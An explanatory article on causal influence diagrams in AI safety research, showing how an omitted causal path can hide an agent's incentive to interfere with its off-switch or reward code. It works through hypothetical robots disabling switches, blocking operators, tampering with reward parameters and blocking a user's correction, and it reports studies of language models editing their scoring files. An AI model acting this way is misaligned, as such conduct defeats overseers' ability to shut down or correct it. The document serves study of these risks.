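# Omitted causal paths from an AI agent's actions to its shutdown or reward mechanism

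## Causal influence diagrams and the incentives they rule out

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes represent an agent's choices, the quantity the agent optimises, and the parts of the world in between, and its arrows show which nodes affect which. AI safety researchers use these diagrams to work out which parts of the world an agent has an incentive to influence. They care especially about the agent's shutdown and reward mechanisms, because an agent that interferes with either becomes hard to correct. They can sometimes prove from a diagram that the agent has no incentive to influence one of these mechanisms, but the proof holds for the real agent only if the diagram includes every causal path from the agent's actions to that mechanism.

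Suppose a warehouse robot earns reward for each box it delivers, and an operator can stop it with a switch on the wall. The designers draw arrows from the operator to the switch, from the switch to the number of boxes delivered (a stopped robot delivers nothing), and from the robot's actions to the number of boxes. They draw no arrow from the robot's actions to the switch, because they are thinking only about its job of moving boxes. The usual analysis of this diagram implies that the robot has no incentive to touch its off-switch. But the robot's arm can reach the switch, and the robot could also keep the operator away by setting a crate in front of it. The analysis is correct for the diagram as drawn, but the diagram is missing the arrow from the robot's actions to the switch. A causal route that exists in the world but is missing from the diagram is an omitted path.

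### Reinforcement learning as a diagram

The robot is a reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error which behaviour brings the most reward over time. The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP). The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function that returns a number for each transition, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. At each time step, the agent observes the state and acts, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. This is a case of maximising expected utility, as the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points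 out, so graphs first developed for decision-making in general also apply to reinforcement learning.

In the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the environment is everything outside the agent. The modeller chooses how much of it to include in the state. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) write in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that for a robot vacuum cleaner, the state may be the position of dirt and obstacles in the house, while for an agent that acts in the wider world, it may be useful for the state to cover the entire universe.

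A causal influence diagram of an MDP has three types of node. Decision nodes (squares) are the agent's choices, utility nodes (diamonds, or octagons in some papers) are what it optimises, and chance nodes (circles) are everything else. Solid arrows run into chance and utility nodes and mean that one variable may causally influence another. Dotted arrows run into decision nodes and mean that the agent knows a variable's value when it decides. The graph has no loops. The formalism is still in use, for example in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), which applies it to the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

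In the diagram of an MDP with three time steps, each of the states $S_1$, $S_2$ and $S_3$ has a solid arrow to its own reward, $R_1$, $R_2$ or $R_3$. Solid arrows also run from $S_1$ and $A_1$ to $S_2$, and from $S_2$ and $A_2$ to $S_3$, where $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the agent's actions. Dotted arrows run from $S_1$ to $A_1$ and from $S_2$ to $A_2$. A directed path is a chain of arrows, each followed in the direction it points. There are directed paths from $A_1$ to $R_2$ through $S_2$, and to $R_3$ through $S_2$ and $S_3$, but none to $S_1$ or $R_1$.

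If the off-switch is modeled as part of the state, this diagram can't rule out an incentive to influence it, because the path from action to reward runs through the state as a whole. To analyze the switch separately, the designers have to give it its own node and decide which arrows enter that node, a decision they got wrong in the warehouse.

### The control incentive

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define an instrumental control incentive ("control incentive" for short) in their Definition 17. Write $D$ for the decision, $X$ for the variable in question, $\mathcal{U}$ for total utility and $\mathbf{pa}^D$ for what the agent observes before it decides. $X_d$ is the value that $X$ would take if the agent chose $d$. $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ is the utility that would result if $X$ took that value while everything else went on as it does under the agent's actual decision.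 There is a control incentive on $X$ if $\mathcal{U}$ and $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ differ in expectation whichever optimal policy $\pi^*$ the agent follows:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\,\mathcal{U} - \mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D\,\big] \neq 0.$$

An earlier version, in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), makes explicit that the inequality must hold for some alternative decision $d$ in some situation that can arise.

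Suppose the warehouse robot delivers ten boxes in a full day, or five if the operator throws the switch at noon, which happens on half of all days. Placing a crate in front of the switch takes the time needed to deliver one box. The robot delivers 7.5 boxes on average without placing the crate and 9 if it places the crate first, so the optimal policy is to place it. Now suppose the robot still spends that time, but the switch behaves as if the crate were not there. The robot then delivers nine boxes on half the days and four on the others, an average of 6.5. Since 6.5 differs from 9, there is a control incentive on the switch.

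The designers' diagram has no arrow from the robot's actions to the switch, so the switch has the same value whatever the robot does. Using the crate would lose a box and gain nothing. The optimal policy is therefore to go straight to work. Both expected utilities equal 7.5, and the difference between them is zero.

An agent can have a control incentive and not act on it. Suppose the crate uses up three boxes instead of one. Placing it now yields 7 boxes, which is worse than 7.5, so the robot leaves the switch alone. The incentive remains because obstructing the switch would raise the total to 10 if the robot could do it without using up any boxes, and the definition considers only that effect. Everitt and colleagues concede in *Agent Incentives* that their graphical results do not help in comparing the strength of incentives. They also note that an agent may affect a variable it has no incentive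 to control, because every optimal policy may affect some variable purely as a side effect. For example, a robot whose reward did not depend on the switch could still back into it and break it.

Designers rarely have numbers like these, but they do not need them to rule out a control incentive. Theorem 18 of the same paper gives a test that uses only the graph. A diagram with a single decision admits a control incentive on $X$ if and only if it has a directed path from the decision to a utility node that passes through $X$.

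A missing path rules out the incentive because replacing $X$ by $X_d$ then leaves expected utility unchanged. If no directed path leads from $D$ to $X$, then $X$ has the same value under every decision, so the replacement doesn't change $X$. If no directed path leads from $X$ to a utility node, then utility is the same for every value of $X$. Conversely, Everitt and colleagues show how to construct a model in which the incentive exists for any diagram with a directed path from $D$ through $X$ to a utility node.

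An analysis restricted to one decision can still cover an agent that acts repeatedly. One can treat the choice of a whole policy as a single decision, or fix the agent's later behaviour and examine one action at a time. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) takes the second approach. Its training method optimises each action only for its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval of how useful the action looks for the future. According to the paper's theorem, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent taking action $a_i$ has a control incentive on every state and reward from step $i$ to the end of the episode, while a MONA agent has one only on the present state, the present reward and the approval.

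### Why a diagram can show only the absence of an incentive

In Theorem 18, "admits" is weaker than "has". A graph records which variables may depend on which, and a model adds the functions and probabilities that specify how. Many models can share one graph. A diagram admits a control incentive on $X$ if at least one model with that graph has the incentive, though a given model may well not have it. Suppose the designers add the missing arrow from the robot's actions to the switch, but the only crates in the building are too low to get in the operator's way. This model has no incentive despite the added path, because the robot's actions don't affect the switch.

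An arrow means that one variable might affect another, so Everitt and colleagues use diagrams in the reward-tampering paper only to show that an agent lacks an instrumental goal, never that it has one. A missing arrow is a much stronger claim because it excludes any direct effect of one variable on the other in every model with that graph. If no directed path leads from the first variable to the second, the graph also excludes indirect effects. The soundness proof relies on these exclusions, and it covers all possible functions and probabilities, but only on the given graph.

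Omitting a real arrow is therefore more dangerous than adding a superfluous one. Every reassuring result depends on a decision to leave certain arrows out, so a wrongly omitted arrow can remove a warning that the designers needed, and nothing else in the analysis will restore it. A superfluous arrow can cause a needless warning, and the designers will then spend time on a danger that does not exist.

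An older criterion would have flagged the warehouse switch. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) asked whether an agent would gain from controlling a variable if it had the power to. They called this an intervention incentive. A diagram allows one if a directed path leads from the variable to utility after dotted arrows that carry no useful information are deleted. The switch has such a path. Carey and colleagues objected that the criterion includes things an agent cannot bring about. For example, a chess program would always have an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation. They added the requirement that the decision can affect the variable. This gives better predictions when the diagram is right, but it makes the result depend on the arrows leading out of the decision, which the warehouse designers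 got wrong. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues had noted that an incentive on a node beyond the agent's reach has no effect if the model is literally true, but that the agent may find a way to influence the node if the model only approximates reality.

*Agent Incentives* lists the need to know the causal relationships as a limitation, but adds that they often follow directly from the design of the agent and its objective. This holds for some arrows, because designers choose what the agent observes and write its objective, so they can often cut the path between a variable and utility on purpose. In the paper's example, a recommender system rewarded for clicks may gain by shifting its users' opinions. Rewarding it instead for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts removes the path from opinions to reward, but only if the model predicts what the original user would click, without the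 effect of earlier recommendations on that user. Arrows that run from the agent's actions into the world are less likely to follow from the design of the agent and its objective. For example, whether a robot can reach a switch depends on the building it operates in.

### Corrigibility, and why designers want an absence of incentive

The warehouse designers wanted their agent to be corrigible. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. They set at least four requirements. The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the breakage. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it,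 even as it modifies itself or builds new agents. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) starts from the same list, but his argument concerns only the tolerance of shutdown. He doubts that the evidence so far justifies the loss of performance that proposed solutions bring.

Almost any goal gives an agent some reason to avoid shutdown, because an agent that keeps running can achieve more. Soares and colleagues thought it a poor design to leave this reason in place and try to block the agent from acting on it, for example by penalizing deception or obstruction of the button. The agent would still gain from finding a method the penalties didn't cover, and they did not want to build a machine that searches for one, even if they expected the search to fail. They compared this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil. Their formal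 conditions for a shutdown button therefore require a utility function that gives the agent no reason to prevent or cause a press. In a causal influence diagram, either reason would be a control incentive on the button.

Such a result is also attractive because it does not depend on how capable the agent is. A locked cabinet around the switch protects it only until the agent learns to open locks, but an agent with no control incentive on the switch has nothing to gain by opening the cabinet. Better planning cannot change that, because Definition 17 refers to optimal policies. Everitt and colleagues claim on these grounds that their designs against reward tampering are robust to arbitrary increases in capability.

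An agent with no control incentive on the shutdown instruction may still not be corrigible. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, discuss utility indifference, which removes this incentive by giving the agent a compensating reward whenever a shutdown instruction arrives. Such an agent may neglect equipment that only matters during shutdown, and it may build other agents that refuse to stop. Carey and Everitt therefore propose a standard for the agent's behaviour. The agent must shut down when the human asks, must make sure that the human asks whenever letting it continue would do more harm than stopping it, and must remain an agent that the human can stop without loss. One can test whether an agent meets this standard without assuming that it maximises anything.

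The robustness to capability also depends on the graph staying correct as the agent improves. An agent that plans better can use causal paths that were always in the world but missing from the designers' diagram. A clumsy robot might work in the warehouse for years without obstructing the switch, and its designers could take that record as support for a diagram that was wrong from the start.

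## How a left-out path produces a false verdict of no incentive

Under Theorem 18, a diagram admits a control incentive on a variable only if a directed path runs from the agent's decision through that variable to a utility node. Deleting an arrow breaks every path that used it and creates none, so it can remove variables from the list of those with a possible control incentive but never add any. Adding an arrow has the opposite effect, since it keeps every existing path and may complete new ones.

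### Missing and superfluous arrows

Each kind of drawing error therefore has a predictable effect. If designers draw an arrow that does not exist in the world, they may wrongly find a possible incentive on a variable that the agent cannot affect. Leaving out an arrow that does exist may lead them to find no incentive on a variable that the agent would gain from controlling.

An extra arrow in the causal diagram never invalidates a verdict of no incentive. Suppose the designers of the warehouse robot draw an arrow from its actions to the off-switch, but a wall prevents the robot from affecting the switch. Theorem 18 still applies, because it covers every way the switch might depend on the robot's actions, including not at all. But if the designers leave out an arrow that belongs in the diagram, the theorem doesn't cover the real system.

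Designers can also correct a false alarm by examining the path that caused it. Everitt and colleagues list false alarms as a limitation in their 2019 paper on intervention incentives, since a graph can permit an incentive that the actual probabilities do not produce. They expect this to be rare when the arrows are right. Meek proved in 1995 that if a graph allows two variables to be dependent, they are dependent in almost all probability distributions on that graph, and Everitt and colleagues think a similar result probably holds for incentives. If so, false alarms come mostly from arrows that should not be there.

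If designers draw every possible arrow, they can't use the diagram to rule out an incentive for any variable between the decision and utility. A diagram with $n$ variables in a fixed causal order has room for $n(n-1)/2$ arrows, and if all of them are present, a path runs from the decision to utility through every variable that lies between the two in the order.

When the designers are unsure which arrows to leave out, Everitt and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis for several possible structures, which takes little work. The designers can also combine the arrows of all the candidate structures into one diagram, provided that they form no loop. Adding arrows never removes a path, so if the combined diagram shows no incentive for a variable, neither does any candidate. The combined diagram can, however, show incentives that appear in none of the candidates, because the first half of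 a path may come from one candidate and the second half from another.

Under the older test for an intervention incentive, adding an arrow can remove a warning, because the test first deletes dotted arrows that carry no useful information. In an example from the 2019 paper, a system recommends how many calories a user should eat. It cannot observe the user's physical activity, so it uses the step count from a fitness tracker as a proxy. The system would gain from a more accurate step count, so the test finds an intervention incentive there. If a new dotted arrow lets the system observe physical activity directly, the step count no longer provides anything useful, so the test deletes the step count's arrow and no longer finds the incentive. Everitt and colleagues prune dotted arrows in the same way in their work on reward tampering, so a dotted arrow that doesn't belong in the diagram can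 produce a false verdict of no incentive there too.

A missing arrow does not immediately produce a false verdict if the diagram already has another path through the same variable. Suppose the warehouse designers draw an arrow from the robot's actions to the switch, because the arm can reach it, but none from the robot's actions to the operator, whom the robot can obstruct with a crate. The diagram still admits a control incentive on the switch. The designers then move the switch out of the arm's reach and delete the arrow. They now find no incentive, although the robot can still keep the operator from the switch. The method carries this risk because each solution in the reward-tampering paper changes the system to remove a problematic path from the diagram, and the verdict is then correct only if no other such path exists.

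### Missing arrows, missing nodes and merged nodes

An omission is easiest to find when both ends of the missing arrow are already in the diagram. One such arrow matters for the counterfactual oracle, a proposal that Stuart Armstrong described in 2017 and that Everitt and colleagues analyse. A question-answering system that earns reward for correct predictions may gain from making its predictions come true. For example, if it predicts that a company will go bankrupt, investors may panic and bankrupt the company. The proposal is to toss a suitably biased coin after each question. On heads, people read the answer and the system earns nothing. On tails, nobody reads the answer, and the system earns 1 if the answer turns out to be correct and −1 if it doesn't.

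The diagram for tails has an arrow from the state of the world to the reward, but none from the answer to the state of the world, so the system has no control incentive on the world. Leaving out that arrow is correct only if people follow the rule that nobody reads the answer. If an employee finds the answer in a log file and passes it to a stock trader, the arrow exists, and the system can again gain from a self-fulfilling prediction. A reviewer who goes through the diagram pair by pair, asking whether one variable could affect the other, will at least consider this arrow.

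In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) turn this pairwise check into an experimental procedure called leave-one-out causal discovery. They observe that modellers often assume a causal model without much justification, and that modelling failures can lead to mistakes in the safety analysis. In their procedure, the experimenter holds every variable except $W$ and $V$ fixed and sets $W$ to different values. If the distribution of $V$ changes under at least one setting of the other variables, the experimenter draws an arrow from $W$ to $V$. In the warehouse, the experimenter would fix what the operator does, make the robot take each of its possible actions, and check the switch each time.

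Given the results of all such interventions, the procedure returns the correct graph, but the number of interventions grows quickly with the number of variables. With ten yes-or-no variables, there are 90 ordered pairs and 256 settings of the other eight variables, so the experimenter may need 23,040 comparisons. Kenton and colleagues mention more efficient methods, which usually require further assumptions. An experimenter can also miss an arrow by leaving out an action. For example, if nobody makes the robot put a crate in front of the switch, the experimenter will not learn what the crate does.

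The procedure finds arrows only among the variables the experimenter includes, so it cannot correct for a missing one. Suppose the warehouse switch is behind glass, and a cable runs from it to a transmitter that stops the robot. The robot can break the cable by driving over it. The designers' diagram contains the operator, the switch, the robot's actions and the number of boxes delivered, but not the cable. All its arrows are correct. The robot can't move the switch, so no arrow should run from its actions to the switch. Breaking the cable does affect the number of boxes, but the diagram already has an arrow from the robot's actions to the boxes. Leave-one-out discovery would return exactly the designers' diagram.

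The finding that the robot has no control incentive on the switch is also correct. But the designers wrongly conclude from this that the robot has no incentive to interfere with its shutdown. The robot may well have a control incentive on the cable, but Theorem 18 applies only to variables in the diagram, and the diagram omits the cable. The designers can therefore get every arrow right and still reach a false conclusion about the shutdown mechanism.

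The formal models behind these diagrams represent omitted factors as random noise. Each node has an exogenous variable, a source of randomness that stands for whatever the modeller has left out, and Everitt and colleagues give these variables a probability distribution that does not depend on the agent's policy. This works for a cable that sometimes fails from age. But nothing in the mathematics prevents a modeller from wrongly treating a cable that the robot can break the same way, which leaves the robot's power over the cable out of the model.

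Designers can also draw a path but overlook what it means because they have merged two variables into one node. In the standard diagram of a Markov decision process, the path from action to reward runs through the whole state. Designers want the control incentive this path permits, since a robot must change the state to deliver boxes. But the state may also contain the reward parameters, the stored numbers that determine how much each outcome is worth. If the agent can reach the computer that stores them, the same path represents both delivering boxes and changing how much a box is worth.

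Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds towards a goal area. Two squares hold reward parameters, and the agent changes a parameter by stepping on its square. As a standard Markov decision process, the grid has the same diagram with or without those squares, so the diagram cannot show whether the agent has a path to reward-function tampering, in which it inappropriately changes the reward function that actually runs. Everitt and colleagues make the path visible by splitting the state and giving the reward parameters their own node.

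Merging nodes preserves paths, because a path through one part of a merged node is also a path through the whole. If the designers find no incentive on a merged node, they can trust that result for each of its parts. A possible incentive on a merged node is much less informative, because it may concern any of the parts. In the grid, the designers expect an incentive on the state and have no reason to look further, so they may wrongly believe that their diagram rules out tampering.

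Whether the reward parameters are merged or missing depends on what the modeller means by "state". They are missing if the state covers only dirt and obstacles, as in the robot vacuum cleaner example, and merged if it covers the whole physical world. The two diagrams look identical, so a reviewer needs the definition of each node as well as the arrows.

### A ten-step example with an off-switch

The effect of a missing arrow is easier to see with numbers. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for each step it works, up to 10 steps. After step 5, an operator tries to shut it down with probability 0.5. The agent can spend step 1 trying to disable the off-switch instead of working, and the attempt succeeds with probability $p$. The earlier example of the warehouse robot with its crate is the case where $p = 1$.

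An agent that works from the start earns 5 by the end of step 5, and it goes on to earn another 5 with probability 0.5. Its expected total is

$$5 + 0.5 \times 5 = 7.5.$$

An agent that tries to disable the switch earns 4 by the end of step 5. It then earns another 5 for certain if the attempt succeeded, and with probability 0.5 if the attempt failed. Its expected total is

$$4 + 5p + (1-p) \times 0.5 \times 5 = 6.5 + 2.5p.$$

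Trying to disable the switch is better for the agent than leaving it alone when $6.5 + 2.5p > 7.5$, which means $p > 0.4$.

The control incentive exists for any $p$ above 0, not only for $p$ above 0.4. Definition 17 compares the utility under an optimal policy with the utility that would result if only the switch behaved as it would have under another decision. When $p$ is below 0.4, the agent works from the start. If the agent still worked in step 1 but the switch behaved as though the agent had tried to disable it, the expected total would rise by $2.5p$ to $7.5 + 2.5p$. When $p$ is above 0.4, the agent tries to disable the switch. If the agent still gave up step 1 but the switch behaved as though it had been left alone, the expected total would fall by $2.5p$ to 6.5.

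At exactly 0.4, both choices are optimal, and so is choosing between them at random. Under Carey and colleagues' definition, the alternative decision can differ for each optimal policy, and for each of these policies at least one of the two decisions makes a difference. The incentive therefore exists at 0.4 as well.

| $p$ | Expected total from working | Expected total from trying to disable | Optimal choice | Control incentive on the switch |
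|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5 | 6.5 | Work | No |
| 0.2 | 7.5 | 7.0 | Work | Yes |
| 0.4 | 7.5 | 7.5 | Either | Yes |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 8.0 | Try to disable | Yes |
| 1 | 7.5 | 9.0 | Try to disable | Yes |

If the designers leave out the arrow from the agent's action to the switch, they in effect assume the first row of the table. In their model, the switch works equally well whatever the agent does, so trying to disable it wastes a step and yields 6.5. They would find no control incentive at any value of $p$, because $p$ does not appear in their model.

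If the true value is 0.2, the designers' verdict is wrong, but they correctly predict that the agent works from the start and earns 7.5 on average. If the true value is 0.6, the agent tries to disable the switch, which lowers the probability that the operator succeeds in stopping it from 0.5 to 0.2. The true causal diagram has the same arrows in both cases. The system could move from the first case to the second if the agent became more skilled or was moved to a building with a flimsier switch.

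The other numbers matter too. If an attempt costs $c$ steps of work, the operator tries to shut the agent down with probability $q$, and $m$ steps remain at that point, then the attempt pays when

$$p \times q \times m > c.$$

In a run of 100 steps with the possible shutdown after step 50, the threshold drops from 0.4 to 0.04. In the original run of ten steps, if the operator tries to shut the agent down only one time in ten, the agent's attempt to prevent shutdown never increases its expected reward, even when the attempt is certain to succeed. The graph is the same in all these cases, and so is the answer to whether a control incentive exists, provided that $p$ is above zero.

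An agent chooses by its own estimate of $p$, which may be wrong. Everitt and colleagues mostly use one diagram for both the world and the agent's beliefs, arguing that a sufficiently intelligent agent will eventually learn most of what matters about its environment. But until an agent learns that it can disable the switch, it may act as if $p$ were zero, and its behaviour will then match the faulty diagram even if $p$ is actually 1.

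Designers who draw the arrow have a reason to measure $p$. If they find that it is 0.3, they know the agent has a control incentive that it does not yet act on, and they can work out how much harder the switch must be to disable before they allow longer runs. If designers leave the arrow out, they see an agent that always works and never touches the switch, whether $p$ is 0 or 0.39, and their model contains no quantity that distinguishes the two cases.

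## Paths through the reward code

In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues redraw the diagram of a Markov decision process twice. The first new diagram gives the reward parameters their own nodes, which reveals a path from the agent's actions through the reward code to its reward. The second shows an agent designed to avoid that path and reveals a longer one through the agent's later decisions.

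### From a fixed reward function to one the agent can change

The simplest diagram represents the reward function by the arrow from each state $S_t$ to its reward $R_t$. The function has no node of its own, so Theorem 18 cannot be used to determine whether the agent would gain from changing it. Everitt and colleagues therefore separate the reward function into a fixed formula and the reward parameters, written $\Theta^R$. If the parameters never change, a single node is enough to represent them, with an arrow to every reward and no incoming arrows. No directed path leads from $A_1$ to $\Theta^R$, so the agent has no control incentive on the parameters.

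This verdict holds only if the agent cannot reach the place where the parameters are stored. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), reinforcement learning theory assumes it cannot, because the theory places the reward mechanism outside the agent's environment. This assumption is false for a real robot, because its reward comes from a program on a computer in the same world that the robot acts in.

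The first redrawing replaces the single node with one for each time step: $\Theta_1^R$, $\Theta_2^R$ and $\Theta_3^R$. The full state at time $t$ now has two parts, the task state $S_t$ and the reward parameters $\Theta_t^R$. The agent's action can affect both parts at the next step, and the reward depends on both, since $R_t = R(S_t; \Theta_t^R)$. Two directed paths now lead from the first action to the second reward:

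$$A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad A_1 \to \Theta_2^R \to R_2.$$

Designers want the agent to use the path through $S_2$. The path through $\Theta_2^R$ represents reward-function tampering, so the diagram now admits a control incentive on the parameters. A particular agent may still lack this incentive, for example if its reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state.

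Redrawing the causal diagram to include an omitted path does not change the physical system. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. An agent could in principle use this bug to rewrite its score. That path existed before anyone found the bug, but a modeller who didn't know about it would have drawn the scoring code as fixed.

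### Rocks and diamonds

The gridworld with rocks and diamonds makes the two paths easy to compare. The reward at each time step is

$$R_t = \Theta^R_{\text{diamond}} \times (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \Theta^R_{\text{rock}} \times (\text{rocks in the goal area}).$$

At the start, the diamond parameter is $+1$ and the rock parameter is $-1$, which matches what the user wants. Each time the agent visits a parameter's square, that parameter switches between $+1$ and $-1$. The grid in the August 2019 edition of the paper contains one diamond and three rocks. If the goal area has room for all four objects, the agent's best result under each setting is as follows.

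| Diamond parameter | Rock parameter | Best contents of the goal area | Agent's reward per step | Value to the user per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | The diamond | 1 | 1 |
| +1 | +1 | The diamond and three rocks | 4 | −2 |
| −1 | +1 | Three rocks | 3 | −3 |
| −1 | −1 | Nothing | 0 | 0 |

An agent that follows the intended policy earns 1 per step once the diamond is in place. An agent that first steps on the rock parameter's square can earn 4 per step, while the user gets $1 - 3 = -2$. Switching both parameters is worse for the agent than switching one, because the diamond then counts against it. If the goal area had room for only two objects, the tampering agent would still earn 2 per step, twice the intended reward. The 2021 edition has one diamond and two rocks, so a tampering agent can earn at most 3 per step there.

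Tampering also takes time. Suppose the visit to the parameter square delays the diamond by four steps, which reduces the agent's reward by 4. After the visit, each rock adds 1 to the reward for every step it spends in the goal area, so a single rock that arrives with more than four steps left outweighs that loss.

### An agent that optimises its current reward function

Everitt and colleagues credit Jürgen Schmidhuber with an early solution, which he proposed for self-modifying programs called Gödel machines. The agent uses its current reward function to evaluate every future it considers, including futures in which the function has changed. At time 1 it scores a possible state $S_2$ with the reward parameters $\Theta_1^R$, even if $\Theta_2^R$ would be different. The agent must therefore be able to calculate a state's reward without visiting it. In the gridworld, designers can give it the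 reward formula and tell it which squares hold the parameters.

$R_2^1$ is the reward that $\Theta_1^R$ assigns to $S_2$. In the diagram for this agent, arrows run to $R_2^1$ from $S_2$ and $\Theta_1^R$ but not from $\Theta_2^R$, so the path $A_1 \to \Theta_2^R \to R_2$ is gone. The agent might still be better off if $\Theta_1^R$ were different, but $\Theta_1^R$ already has its value when the agent chooses $A_1$, so there is no path from $A_1$ to $\Theta_1^R$ either. In the grid, the agent considers switching the rock parameter and filling the goal area, finds that this is worth $-2$ under its current reward function, and delivers only the diamond.

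A small experiment supports this analysis. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* (Everitt, Kumar and Hutter) used a version of the grid in which the agent changes the reward by pushing words around, as in the puzzle game *Baba Is You*. A standard reinforcement learning agent soon learned to push the reward word and collect rocks, which were more plentiful than diamonds. The agent that optimised its current reward function left the word alone. It collected less reward than the standard agent but did much better at gathering diamonds. The experimenters trained separate value functions for rocks and diamonds and let the current reward description determine which one the agent followed, so the agent could still switch to rocks if it pushed the word by accident.

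### The path through the agent's later decisions

At time 2, the agent again optimises its current reward function, which is now $\Theta_2^R$. Its second action therefore depends on $\Theta_2^R$. If the first agent's rewards depend on the second action, and the first agent takes this into account when it plans, the diagram needs an arrow from $\Theta_2^R$ to $A_2$. Drawing it completes a new path:

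$$A_1 \to \Theta_2^R \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3^1.$$

The agent's first action can change the next reward parameters, which determine what the agent will try to achieve at time 2. Its second action then affects the task state at time 3, and the original reward function $\Theta_1^R$ assigns a reward to that state. Everitt and colleagues treat the two decisions as if different agents made them, because the decisions may serve different reward functions. To the agent choosing $A_1$, the choice of $A_2$ is then an event in the world that it can influence.

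The path represents an incentive to preserve the reward function. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents would generally have such an incentive, since an agent that comes to want something else will stop working for what it wants now. For example, an agent that wants diamonds has reason to make sure it still wants them at the next step.

This can be useful, because the agent will protect its reward function from accidents and vandals. But a user who corrects a faulty reward function also changes $\Theta_2^R$. In the 2021 version of the grid, the initial parameters wrongly reward rocks. Suppose an episode lasts 30 steps, and the agent has put both rocks in the goal area by step 10. The user then sets the rock parameter to $-1$, and the agent, following the corrected function, removes the rocks at once. Under the original function, the two rocks would have earned $2 \times 20 = 40$ over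 the remaining steps. If the agent can block the correction by spending three steps early on, it delivers both rocks three steps later and loses only 6, so an agent that foresees its own later behaviour will block the correction.

The first diagram of the agent that optimises its current reward function did not contain this path. The agent's designers had removed its reason to make the reward function more generous, so a reader who saw only that diagram could conclude that the agent would leave the reward function alone. Everitt and colleagues write that the agent generally needs some way to recognise which changes come from the user if it is to combine self-preservation with corrigibility.

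### Three assumptions as missing arrows

Everitt and colleagues also consider agents built to ignore future reward changes, which choose $A_1$ as if $A_2$ would also serve the original reward function. In such an agent's model, the dotted arrow from $\Theta_2^R$ to $A_2$ carries no useful information. Deleting it breaks the preservation path, so the agent has no control incentive on $\Theta_2^R$. In the 2021 edition, this result requires the reward function to be private and uninformative, and rewards to be state-based. Each of these three assumptions excludes an arrow that some real systems have.

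A private reward function has no direct effect on the task state, so the diagram omits the arrow from $\Theta_2^R$ to $S_3$. Adding it would restore the path $A_1 \to \Theta_2^R \to S_3 \to R_3^1$. The assumption of privacy fails when someone else can read the reward function and respond to it. Suppose a purchasing agent keeps its reward function in a folder that its suppliers' software can read. The suppliers see a heavy penalty for late delivery and raise their prices for fast shipping. The agent can get better prices by reducing the penalty in the file, even though it still evaluates the outcome using the original penalty. Everitt and colleagues cite a related case from game theory, in which programs read each other's source code before they cooperate, and changing one's own reward function can be essential to making a good deal.

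With an uninformative reward function, the agent learns nothing useful about the rest of the world by reading the parameters. In the diagram, no arrow runs to $\Theta_2^R$ from an unobserved fact that also affects later states. If such an arrow exists, the dotted arrow from $\Theta_2^R$ to $A_2$ carries useful information, so the test can no longer delete it and the path $A_1 \to \Theta_2^R \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3^1$ returns. For example, an engineer may inspect a warehouse floor, find that one aisle is unsafe, and lower the reward for boxes from that aisle. A robot that cannot see the hazard can learn of it from the new parameters. It may then gain by provoking the engineer into further updates, or by making sure an update arrives before it chooses a route.

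State-based rewards depend only on the task state, so the current reward function assigns no value to the later parameters' settings. Adding the missing arrow from $\Theta_2^R$ to $R_2^1$ restores $A_1 \to \Theta_2^R \to R_2^1$, which is almost the path that the agent's design was supposed to remove. For example, an agent could maintain a server and earn a point for every configuration file that passes a check. If one of those files holds the agent's reward parameters, the current reward function gives the agent a reason to edit them.

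The August 2019 edition was less explicit. It stated without qualification that agents of this kind "lack a reward function tampering incentive", so a designer who relied on that claim alone would not have known which arrows to check. An earlier passage had introduced privacy as a simplification, and a footnote to the argument for the claim mentioned the arrows from $\Theta_2^R$ to $S_3$ and from later parameters to the reward, warning that the argument fails if the arrow to $S_3$ exists. The footnote did not mention informative reward functions. That edition mostly dealt with agents that already know how the world works, which have little left to learn from the parameters, and it described the extension to other agents as usually straightforward.

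### Language models that edit their scoring code

A coding agent often works in a folder that also contains the tests or script used to score its work. If the agent can edit those files, it can change its reward by changing a few lines of text. Denison and colleagues reported an early example in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), in which language models manipulated files that defined their reward function. However, *Alignment Tampering* (2026) notes that the actual training did not use those files, so there was no causal path from the models' edits to the reward that trained them. The experiment showed that models could tamper with reward code, but not how readily they would learn to do so if tampering increased their reward.

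*Countdown-Code* (2026) uses a test environment in which models can edit both their solution and the file that tests it. Some models learned to exploit the flawed reward during reinforcement learning without any examples to copy. Others did so only after training on demonstrations that included a trace amount of cheating. The environment covers only this kind of write access, and the cheating in it is overt.

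In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to answer a question and then grade their own answer. In one condition, the model's grade was its reward. In another, the model received the same two-step prompt, but the reward came from an external measure of the answer's quality. These two conditions differed only in whether there was a causal path from the grade to the reward. A control condition had no self-grading.

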